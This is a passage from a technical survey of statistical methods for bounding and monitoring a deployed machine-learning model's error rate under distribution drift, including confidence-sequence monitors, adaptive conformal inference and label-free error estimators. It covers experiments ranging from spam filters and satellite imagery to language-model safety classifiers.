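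These guarantees are less useful as numerical bounds. In the proof, each percentage point of sampling error adds 21 points to the guarantee. The guarantee also includes the actual drift within the window, which the developers do not know. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that no one can estimate the drift error from the data with only one example from each distribution.

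Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, apply a similar idea to estimating a fixed model's current error. They group the labelled data into periods, such as weeks, and assume that the data within each period come independently from one distribution. They compare the average loss over each window of the most recent periods with the average over every shorter window, and treat any difference too large to be sampling error as evidence of drift. They then choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and sampling error. If the distribution last changed K periods ago, the method is about as accurate, up to a logarithmic factor, as if the developers had known K.

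Because the current period has several labelled cases, developers can also calculate a bound from the data. Older data can make the estimate more accurate, but the bound that follows directly from the proof is never tighter than one that uses the current period alone.

Han and colleagues tested their adaptive method by using it to choose between prediction models, which is a related but different task. The models estimated the share of papers about deep learning in 200 weeks of machine-learning preprints and predicted prices in 192 months of Dubai apartment sales. The best fixed window they tried was 64 weeks for the preprints but only 4 months for the apartments. The adaptive method came fairly close to the best result in both cases. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well in both, but developers would not have known that in advance.

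Later work refines these methods. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) reduces the computation that Mazzetto and Upfal's approach needs, but its bound is looser by a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) analyses averages in which each past period has its own weight. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) selects the largest window that shows no significant shift when compared with shorter windows.

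All these methods can learn only about past drift. If traffic switches to a different input just after the test, as in an earlier example, an adaptive method gives the same error rate as it would have without the switch, because the data are the same. To draw any conclusion about the next month's error rate, the developers have to assume some connection between past and future drift.

### When drift follows a stable law

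Traffic may keep changing while the pattern of change stays the same. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (Peng, Zhang and Tang, 2025) models this with a Markov chain, in which the next data distribution depends only on the present one. The chain moves among finitely many distributions and eventually reaches a steady state. The paper bounds a measure of the long-term performance of a shared model trained by many devices.

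A fixed model's long-run error rate is the average of its error rates in each state, weighted by the share of time that traffic spends there, as in the earlier example with two regimes. Developers need test data from every state to calculate this average, and traffic could still spend the next month in the worst state.

A different assumption gives a bound for the next period without a list of states. Suppose developers know a fixed model's error rates in 19 past months and assume that these months and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the months would not change the joint probabilities of their error rates. Each of the 20 months is then equally likely to have the highest error rate. The probability that the next month is worse than all 19 past months is therefore 1/20, or less if ties are possible. So with probability at least 95%, the next month's error rate will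 be no higher than the worst past rate.

This argument allows any amount of change in the distribution between months and any dependence among inputs within a month, as long as the months are exchangeable. If the developers label a random sample of the same size each month, the bound applies to the error rate in next month's sample. To cover the whole month, they need to add an allowance for sampling error.

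The number of past months matters more than the number of cases in each month. With 19 past months, even a million labelled cases per month would not raise the guaranteed confidence above 95%. Reaching 99% takes 99 past months. Longer deployments also need more history. The chance that at least one of the next 12 months is worse than all 19 past months can be as high as 12/31, or about 39%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developers would need 228 past months, or 19 years.

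Exchangeability is also a stronger assumption than stationarity. For example, an error rate might climb steadily for 100 months, drop back to its starting level and repeat the cycle. If the record starts at a random point in the cycle, this process is stationary. But the 20th month in the record has an 81% chance of being worse than all of the previous 19, because it is worse unless the rate dropped between the first month and the 20th. An upward trend also violates exchangeability. Developers can look for trends and cycles in their records, but finding none does not prove that the next month will be exchangeable with the past ones.

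The past months must also be comparable to the months after release. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a table with a row for each model, trained on data up to a certain period, and a column for each test period. Only the columns after a model's training period resemble deployment. Before release, developers could set aside 19 recent months, train on older data and test on each of those months. If they later retrain on all the data, the bound does not apply to the new model. Even if they keep the original model, releasing it can break exchangeability, for example if spammers start writing messages to get past the new filter.

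### Worst-case evaluation over a stated set of shifts

Developers can also state which shifts they want to cover and calculate the highest error rate that any of them could cause. The total variation and likelihood-ratio bounds give this worst case over all distributions within a given distance or ratio of the test distribution. A more specific set of shifts can give a smaller upper bound.

The classifier with a 1% error rate on ordinary inputs and a 21% error rate on unusual ones can't exceed 21% overall if those two rates stay the same. If unusual inputs also never exceed 30% of traffic, its overall error rate is at most 7%. The likelihood-ratio bound for the same increase was higher, at 12%, because it also allowed for changes within each group. The 7% bound holds for any sequence of shifts within these limits, including a sudden jump on the day of release, so the developers don't have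 to assume that drift is slow.

When the test is finite, the bound needs a margin for sampling error in each group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 independent test cases were unusual and the observed error rates were exactly 1% for ordinary inputs and 21% for unusual ones. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each group at 97.5% confidence, gives upper limits of about 2.4% and 27.1%. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and if unusual inputs make up 30% of traffic, the worst-case overall error rate is about 9.8%. With the same observed error rates but 5,000 test cases from each group, the worst case would be about 8.9%. Testing more unusual inputs therefore gives a tighter bound, even though the test looks less like current traffic.

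Some shifts do not fit into a few groups, such as a gradual change in the lighting of photographs. For these, developers can use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the old inputs to make their distribution match the new one. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this distance in a method for deciding whether to replace one model with another. Part of their analysis covers a fixed model under covariate shift. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then

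change in expected loss ≤ L × Wasserstein distance.

For example, if L is 0.5 and developers want to cover shifts of up to 0.02 units, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.01. The bound requires a loss that changes gradually, but a count of mistakes jumps from 0 to 1. Developers can instead use a gradual loss that is never lower than the count of mistakes, though this usually makes the bound looser.

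L is hard to establish for a large model. Anjidani and colleagues estimate it from how sharply the loss changes around held-out examples, taking a high percentile such as the 99th. They state that their final bound holds only if this estimate is at least as large as the true L. It is also hard to check whether real traffic has stayed within the stated distance when inputs have many dimensions. The allowance for sampling error in their distance estimate shrinks so slowly that, with 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as much data.

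## Monitoring with labelled deployment data

Developers can keep a test result current by labelling a sample of the traffic after release. Evaluators use these labels to measure the model, not to improve it as the online learners described earlier do. If the evaluators pick requests at random from last month's traffic, Hoeffding's inequality applies however much the traffic changed during the month, because the randomness comes from their selection.

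Evaluators need about 600 labels to bound the error rate at 5 percentage points above the sample's error rate with 95% confidence, and about 15,000 for a margin of 1 point. These numbers don't depend on how many requests the model receives. A sample of 600 can still miss a rise of 5 points. If the error rate rises from a known 2% to 7%, the lower limit from 600 labels will be about 2%, so roughly half of all samples will fail to show the rise. Evaluators using Hoeffding's inequality need about 2,400 labels to detect it with 95% reliability.

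### Tracking the error rate continuously

The Hoeffding check is valid when evaluators run it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. If they repeat it every day and raise an alarm at the first bad result, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard lower limit that should fail 10% of the time. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once quickly rose above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee but makes real problems harder to detect.

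Their own method has four steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's error probability from the test data.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, for rises that are too small to matter.
3. After release, keep updating a lower confidence limit on the running risk as labels arrive.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

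The lower limit in step 3 comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If the running risk never exceeds the error probability before release by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

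Evaluators can build a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against a claimed error rate, such as 5%. The gambler starts with $1, doubles the money whenever the model makes a mistake, and loses one nineteenth of it whenever the model is right. If the claim is true, the game is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, evaluators can reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter when that happens. If the true error rate is 10%, reaching $20 typically takes about 145 labels. The lower limit of the confidence sequence is the smallest error rate that such bets have not yet ruled out.

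A betting-based confidence sequence can need far fewer labels than Hoeffding's inequality when mistakes are rare, because it uses their low variance. But the version in Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes a constant error probability. For changing traffic, they use a different confidence sequence, which still requires independent cases.

For the earlier classifier with 200 mistakes on 10,000 test cases, Hoeffding's upper limit at 97.5% confidence is about 3.4%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the alarm threshold is 4.4%, so if the error probability rises to 7% on the day of release, the alarm will eventually go off. With a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold would be 8.4%, and the same rise would probably never trigger the alarm.

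A late rise in the error rate takes longer to detect because the running risk averages over everything since release. If the classifier errs on 2% of the first 10,000 labelled cases and 7% after that, the running average needs about another 9,000 labelled cases to reach 4.4%. To react faster, evaluators can start a new test at every labelled case and raise an alarm whenever any of these tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, or 1,000 cases for δ = 0.001.

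All these limits apply only to the period the evaluators have already observed, so they would give no warning of the next switch in the process with two inputs. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the risk has not risen, because the method limits false alarms but not missed increases. Evaluators can calculate an upper limit on the running risk from the upper bound of a confidence sequence, but that limit also covers only the period up to the latest label.

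### Experiments with harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on simulated points from two overlapping classes. Class 1 made up 25% of the 1,000 test points. They used the best possible classifier for this mix, then varied class 1's share of the traffic from 10% to 90%. Their design implies an error rate of about 13% before the shift and 26% if class 1 grows to 75% of traffic. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points, supplied up to 2,000 labelled cases in batches of 50, and repeated each setting 250 times. Larger rises in the error rate triggered the alarm sooner, and limits that adapt to the variance needed fewer labels than Hoeffding-type limits. In a second simulation, the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85%, increasing by 10 percentage points after every 200 cases. The method for changing traffic consistently detected the harmful rise in the running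 risk.

They also trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then ran it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 points and 50 runs for each distortion. Of the distortions shown, which included motion blur and added zigzag lines, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest change. Retraining the network several times gave the same result.

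In another experiment, a network gave each photograph a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set would miss the correct one at most 10% of the time. The experiment added three levels of artificial fog and used a monitor designed to raise an alarm if the miss rate rose by more than 5 percentage points. Only the heaviest fog consistently set off the alarm. A monitor that reacts to any change in the images could have raised an alarm for the lighter fog too.

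Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their method with conformal test martingales, which test whether the data all come independently from one distribution. When class 1 made up 75% of traffic from the first case onwards, the error rate was double what it had been in the test. The martingales did not detect this because the new traffic also came independently from one distribution. In experiments under other conditions, reported in *WATCH* (2025), a later version called weighted martingales detected harmful concept shifts more than three times faster than comparable sequential tests of the loss.

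The open-source library MAPIE implements the Podkopaev–Ramdas method. In its worked example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper limit before release is 8% and the alarm threshold is 13%. On streams of 800 labelled cases, the monitor raises no alarm when nothing changes and detects both an abrupt shift and a slow drift.

Evaluators can reduce the labelling work by having a second model label most of the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these synthetic labels with a few true ones to compute a lower bound on the running risk. The bound's guarantee against false alarms holds even if the synthetic labels are wrong.

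### Late and missing labels

In many applications the correct answer arrives weeks or years after the prediction. If every label takes four weeks, today's error estimate is valid for traffic from four weeks ago. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier with an alarm for a drop of more than 5% in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. With instant labels, the alarm goes off shortly after the classifier starts to deteriorate. With delays of months to years, described in the paper as realistic for this use, the alarm never goes off during the simulation.

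Labels that never arrive can also bias the estimate. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that in lending and medical screening the model's decisions determine which labels become known. Suppose a lender's model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 accepted ones default. The measured error rate is 5%, but the rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 4% (if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid) to 24% (if all of them would have). More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. The lender could narrow it by approving a random sample of the applicants the model rejects.

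Prati and de Faria provisionally count each unlabelled case according to the model's own probabilities. The bias of the resulting estimate depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, and in their experiments the method only partly corrected several measures. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes the same dependence on calibration in monitoring methods that use no labels.

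They also warn that detectors based on the error rate can react to a change in how common each class is, even if the model handles each class as well as before, so they track the error rate within each class. An alarm caused by a new mix of classes may mislead someone diagnosing the model, but it still reflects a real rise in the deployed error rate, as in the first simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

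### Adaptive conformal inference

A system that is allowed to return a set of answers can use labels to control its future miss rate as well as measure its past one. Suppose a model predicts a price of $100, and 90% of its recent errors were below $4. *Conformal inference* then returns the interval from $96 to $104. Such intervals miss the true price about 10% of the time if past and future cases are exchangeable, but they may miss far more often if the traffic changes.

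Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the intervals after each answer. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the level that the system uses at step t, and err_t equal to 1 if the answer set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. A lower level means a wider interval. At a level of 0.05, for example, the interval would cover 95% of recent errors.

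If the level falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer. It then cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above one, it returns an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

| miss rate − α | ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

With a step size of 0.01, an initial level of 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the bound is 0.91/1,000, so the miss rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. With 1,000 cases, the gap could be as large as 9.1 percentage points.

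This bound holds for every sequence of inputs and answers, so developers can state it before release without assuming any limit on drift, as long as they keep receiving the correct answers. By the same argument, there are at most 100 plus (1 + 2γ)/γ misses, or 202 in total, in any 1,000 consecutive cases, including those in later periods.

The bound applies to the answer sets and does not limit how often the model's single best answer is wrong. It can also hold even if the sets become uninformative. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the traffic changes so much that every finite interval misses. After at most a short initial run of misses, the system returns all possible answers nine times out of ten and misses on the tenth. It meets the target exactly, but its answers are useless. Anyone who relies on this guarantee therefore has to monitor the size of the sets as well.

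Gibbs and Candès tried the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage and a step size of 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which fixed-level intervals clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed-level intervals stopped covering the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' two-year average coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. Coverage varied much more when Gibbs and Candès measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility.

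They also reconstructed the 2020 US election night, predicting votes in about 3,000 counties in order of time zone. The fixed-level intervals' coverage dropped sharply when results from a new time zone began to arrive, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed near 90%.

### The price of a guaranteed miss rate

A larger step size tightens the bound, but *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) notes that it also produces infinite intervals more often. Later methods therefore combine several step sizes or reduce the step over time. If the traffic doesn't change, a case Gui, Barber and Ma study in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a constant step keeps moving the intervals in response to chance.

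Even a perfect method, with exactly a 10% chance of missing each time, will miss more often in some runs than in others. Over 10 million cases, the standard deviation of its number of misses is about 950. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above always keeps the total within 91 of the target, so it has to correct for chance variation. Gui and colleagues prove that the threshold matches the size of this variation. If the permitted gap in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still match ordinary conformal inference, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent and identically distributed. A stricter requirement forces larger departures from the ideal sets.

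Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, analyses a requirement that the number of misses never exceed its quota. With a 10% target, the first miss is allowed no earlier than the tenth case, so the first nine sets must contain every possible answer. Under certain conditions on how set size depends on the miss rate, the total extra size keeps growing with the number of cases, T, even if the developers know the distribution exactly. It grows like log T if they judge the method only by the total at a known end date, and like √T if they judge it by its worst moment in hindsight.

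Late labels weaken the bound too. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that with a delay of τ cases, the method behaves like τ separate copies, each receiving only one label in τ. In the example with 100,000 cases, a delay of 40 cases increases the possible gap from 0.09 to 3.6 percentage points, and a delay of 1,000 increases it to 91 points, which is too large to bound the error rate. The paper's simulations also suggest that the practical effect depends on how long past errors remain informative, so that a delay of ten steps matters much more if errors are related for only a few steps than if they are related for hundreds.

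Smaller sets are also not always more useful. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, choose sets according to the losses from the decisions that follow, such as whether a factory should cut its electricity use before a possible price spike. Their method keeps the long-run miss rate on target and had a lower average loss than the alternatives they tried on four data sets.

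### When a model's adaptation hides the drift

Some models keep learning from the labels that evaluators use to monitor them. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, found that such a model can correct itself so quickly that a common type of drift detector misses the change. They studied an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from each labelled case and replaces trees when their error rates change.

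These detectors keep a running total of excess mistakes. After each case, the detector adds 1 for a mistake or 0 for a correct answer, then subtracts the normal error rate and a small allowance. The total cannot fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 25 points and the allowance is 1 point, the total grows by an average of 0.24 per case and needs about 208 cases to reach a threshold of 50. If the error rate has returned to normal by then, the total starts to fall and the detector raises no alarm.

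In simulations with a threshold of 50, the detector caught fewer than 1% of changes. With a threshold of 25, it missed all jumps below 11 points, missed about 8% of jumps near 33 points, and missed 96% of 50-point jumps. The largest changes were hard to detect because the forest adapted to them fastest.

Minato and colleagues also simulated financial time series, with 1,080 runs for each combination of model and detector. A similar cumulative detector found none of the 1,080 changes when monitoring the adaptive forest, but 932 when monitoring a single tree that had no way to replace outdated parts. To find out why, they switched parts of the forest's adaptation on and off. Learning within the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%. The first replacement still affected detection near the threshold. For jumps of 33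 points, the detector found 49 of 100 changes without any replacements, 18 with only the first replacement, and none with the full forest.

The effect occurs only when labels arrive immediately, the forest checks for changes after nearly every case, and the detector accumulates evidence. The ADWIN detector, which compares average error rates in different parts of a recent window, found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest. On real data with a substantial normal error rate, the forest could instead lead to too many alarms. In one stream of insect measurements with a single true change, premature tree replacements in the forest contributed to 86 alarms, compared with 7 for the single tree.

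The detector misses this kind of change because the error rate has recovered, so a missed alarm does not mean that users are still getting bad answers. But the operators do not learn that the traffic has changed, or that the model now depends on a continuing supply of labels.

Swapping the adaptive forest for one that never replaces its trees restored most of the detections (913 of 1,080). But after the largest simulated change, that forest was only about 75% accurate, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. Operators could avoid this loss by using the adaptive model to answer users while the detector monitors a frozen copy on the same labelled cases.

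## Experiments on estimating error without labels

Labels can arrive late or never, so researchers have tried to estimate a deployed model's error rate from its unlabelled traffic. Unlike the self-adaptive learners described earlier, which learn from unlabelled inputs, these estimators use them to measure a fixed model. Researchers test an estimator on labelled data by hiding the labels from it and comparing its estimate with the true error rate. Some estimates have been within about 2 percentage points of the true rate on average and others more than 30 points off, depending largely on whether the estimator's assumption fits the change in the data.

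### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Suppose 30% of next month's emails advertise a new product, and a spam filter lets all of these ads through. They might all be spam, or the recipients might have asked for every one of them. The emails and the filter's decisions are the same in both cases, so an estimator without labels has to give the same error rate for both. The true error rates differ by 30 percentage points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 15 points in one of the two cases.

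*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this argument. Every classifier's error rate on the new inputs can be determined if and only if a single rule for the correct answers is compatible with the labelled data and the researchers' assumptions. If two rules are compatible, some classifier has a different error rate under each, and no method can determine from the data which is right.

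*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a larger sample of inputs shows more precisely which inputs arrive, but not which of the compatible answers are correct. An estimator therefore needs an assumption that connects the new data to the old. The paper lists covariate shift, label shift and a cap on how much more likely any input-answer pair can become, like the factor k in the likelihood-ratio bound.

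### What different estimators assume

*Importance weighting* assumes covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer to a given input stays the same. It weights each test case by the frequency of that kind of input in the traffic divided by its frequency in the test. In the earlier example, unusual inputs grow from 5% to 30% of traffic, so each unusual test case gets a weight of 6 and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.74. These weights give the 7% error rate calculated earlier. The method cannot give weight to a kind of input that never appeared in the test.

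*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on such estimators has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It studies cases where the population and data quality change together. For example, a hospital might start treating older patients in the same month that one of its sensors fails.

Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same. This assumption suits problems in which the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes a method for this case called black box shift estimation. Suppose 10% of the patients in a test had a disease, and a classifier flagged 80% of them and 5% of the healthy patients. It flagged 12.5% of all patients, and its error rate was 6.5%. Later it flags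 35% of patients. If the 80% and 5% rates still hold, 40% of patients must now have the disease, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%. The error rate is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as its outputs differ enough between classes and every class in the traffic also appeared in the test.

In the test, 36% of flagged patients were healthy and 2.3% of unflagged patients were ill. If we instead assume that these two percentages stay the same, the estimated new error rate is about 14%. We cannot tell from the share of flagged patients which estimate is right.

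Other estimators use the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. A model is *calibrated* if its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proves this separately for each verdict of a safety classifier, and stresses that the result requires the model to be calibrated on current traffic and that drift can destroy this calibration. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class, because calibration suffers when some classes are much more common than others.

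A second model can also predict where the first one goes wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can be easier than the original task, because the second model only needs to recognise the groups that the first one handles badly. The second model's predictions have to remain useful after the shift. Some researchers instead estimate error from how often two models disagree. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Their disagreement then understates the error rate.

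### Early methods and later tests

One early method uses the measured size of a shift to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Elsahar and Galle, in *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, describe their 2019 experiments with more than 500 simulated changes of domain. They used a few labelled data sets from different domains to fit a line relating a measure of the shift to the loss of accuracy, then used the line to predict the loss in a new domain. Each model needed its own line, because shifts of the same measured size hurt some models more than others. With the best measure, the prediction error was 2.15% for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.89% for identifying parts of speech. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) develops this idea by training an evaluator on many models so that it can predict the accuracy of a new one.

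The 2022 paper with the general proof also introduced *average thresholded confidence*, or ATC. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the test error rate, say 2%. If 7% of later traffic falls below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 7%. ATC doesn't need 90% confidence to mean 90% accuracy, but low confidence must be as closely related to mistakes in the traffic as it was in the test. In experiments published in 2026, that relationship did not hold for radar detectors, and a monitor based on ATC raised false alarms on a safety classifier's unchanged traffic.

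*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data and found that the points often lay close to a straight line. If models with 80% and 90% accuracy on the original data have 60% and 75% on the shifted data, a model with 85% on the original data should have about 67.5% on the shifted data. Fitting the line requires labels from the shifted data, so the method saves labelling only for later models. A successor, *Agreement on the Line* (2022), measures how often models agree with one another.

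*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that researchers usually judge the strength of the pattern by R², which measures how closely the points follow the line. It adds a second measure of performance because accuracy can be too insensitive when the classes are uneven in size. A close fit among existing models does not guarantee that the next model will follow the line.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together reverse this correlation, so that models with better test results do worse on the shifted data. A developer who chose the model with the lowest test error could therefore be choosing one of the worst for deployment. For linear classifiers, they also proved that the error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

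### Shifts made by the experimenters

Amoukou and colleagues extended the monitoring method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to unlabelled traffic. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They then use labelled data to choose the threshold that best separates inputs with large errors from the rest. After release, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the threshold, and raise an alarm if that share rises too far.

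The second model only needs to rank errors roughly. In most of Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error size. But their guarantee against false alarms also assumes that low-error inputs the second model wrongly places above the threshold don't become more common after release. When they checked this assumption with the hidden labels, it held only about half the time. The increase was usually small, often below one percentage point. Subtracting it from the lower limit would restore the guarantee, but nobody can measure it without labels.

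The main set of shifts came from four tables of data, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The researchers removed 80% of the training examples with high or low values of one feature, or all examples from one category, so that the first model would handle that group badly. They then gradually brought the group back in the simulated traffic. The same test with access to the true errors classed 2,971 of the 7,273 generated shifts as harmful. On average across the experiments, the method without labels detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

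This design favours an error predictor. From the description, the experimenters appear to have removed examples only from the first model's training data, so the labelled data used to fit the second model still included the neglected group. The second model could therefore learn where the first was weak before that group became common. It would have no labelled examples of an entirely new kind of input.

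Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron, which trains a second classifier to match the first on old data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on new data. It raises an alarm when disagreement is high. In one comparison, the first 1,300 inputs contained no shift, but Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials after 100 inputs and in 1,493 after 1,000. With 8,593 inputs, it detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor detected 74%, with 4% false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues explain that a flexible second classifier may be able to disagree with the first on the new data even if the first is right about all of it.

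Sandoval and Topcu estimated the correctness of safety classifiers, which label each exchange between a user and a language model as safe or unsafe. They trained small models called probes to read a classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict agrees with a written policy. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because the two kinds of mistake differ. A language model supplied the reference answers, which matched human labels in 92% to 93% of cases. On held-out data without drift, the estimated probabilities were off by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average.

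In their drift experiment, they monitored one classifier by counting how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict fell below a threshold. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges. They then mixed in a category of content the probes had not been trained on, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 exchanges. They did ten runs for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic.

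The same monitor also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams without drift, a false-alarm rate of about 16%. This is within the 30% that the design allowed, but much higher than the 5% that researchers usually accept. The 90 streams were random variations on a single stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones.

A monitor based on ATC and set to the same 30% allowance raised an alarm on all 90 streams to which no drift had been added. The share of low-confidence cases was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the later data, and the monitor added up this small difference until the total reached the alarm threshold. With a stricter allowance of 5%, it raised 8 or 87 false alarms, depending on how Sandoval and Topcu set the threshold.

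A simpler monitor compared the distribution of the classifier's scores in recent and older traffic, without estimating correctness. It detected all 100 introduced shifts and raised no false alarms on the 90 streams, but it typically raised the alarm later, when the new category made up 13.4% of traffic. Estimating correctness therefore gave an earlier warning here but was not necessary for detection. The experiment scored alarms rather than error estimates, so it does not show how close the estimated error rate stayed to the true one during the drift.

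In five further experiments, Sandoval and Topcu introduced one category after another and recalibrated the monitor after each successful update of the probes. Two of these experiments ended when a new category raised no alarm. Their procedure collects labels only after an alarm, so they had none to show whether the missed changes were harmless. The method has not been tested on drift in live deployment, and it requires access to the classifier's internal state.

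### Shifts that occurred over time

Satellite images record real changes between years and regions, so they can be used to test a model without artificial shifts. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, trained a model to recognise 62 kinds of land use and tested it on images from later years. Its accuracy was about 60% for 2013, 62% for 2014, 58% for 2015, 55% for 2016 and 49% for 2017. From 2016 to 2017, accuracy fell from 58% to 47% in Europe but rose from 54% to 60% in Asia.

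Their suitability filter checks whether a model is at least as accurate on new data as on test data, give or take a chosen margin. It works as follows:

1. Calculate twelve signals from the model's outputs for each input, such as its confidence.
2. Use separate labelled data to learn how these signals relate to the probability of a correct answer.
3. Average the estimated probabilities over the test data and over the new data.
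4. Return "suitable" if a statistical test finds that the second average is not below the first by more than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

If the calibration errors on the old and new data are known, Pouget and colleagues can adjust the margin so that unsuitable data pass at most 5% of the time. They state that no guarantee is possible without this information and suggest collecting a small labelled sample from users at regular intervals. They did not adjust the margin this way in their main experiments.

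The filter still did well with a margin of zero. It passed 1.8% of unsuitable data sets from new years and regions, and 2.7% of those from the same source as the training data. It never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. Its mistakes came mostly when accuracy had changed by less than 3 points, where it sometimes passed slightly worse data or failed to pass slightly better data. The full set of nearly 29,000 experiments used only 46 sets of user images and three trained models in different combinations, so it provides much less independent evidence than the total suggests.

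These decisions were better than the accuracy estimates they were based on. The filter often overestimated accuracy on the shifted images, and by more when the true accuracy had fallen further. With a margin of zero, this rarely changed the decision, because the true fall was larger than the overestimate. With a wider margin, it could change the decision more often. For example, if accuracy falls by 8 points and the filter overestimates the new accuracy by 4, the apparent fall is only 4 points. A filter with a margin of 5 points could then return "suitable", although one with a margin of zero would detect the fall.

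The choice of signals also mattered. A filter that used only the spread of the model's raw scores passed 81% of the unsuitable data sets from new years and regions, while one that used only energy, another summary of the raw scores, passed 0.8%. Developers could have spotted this problem before release, because the spread signal was already poorly calibrated on the original data. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift and to users who provide representative data.

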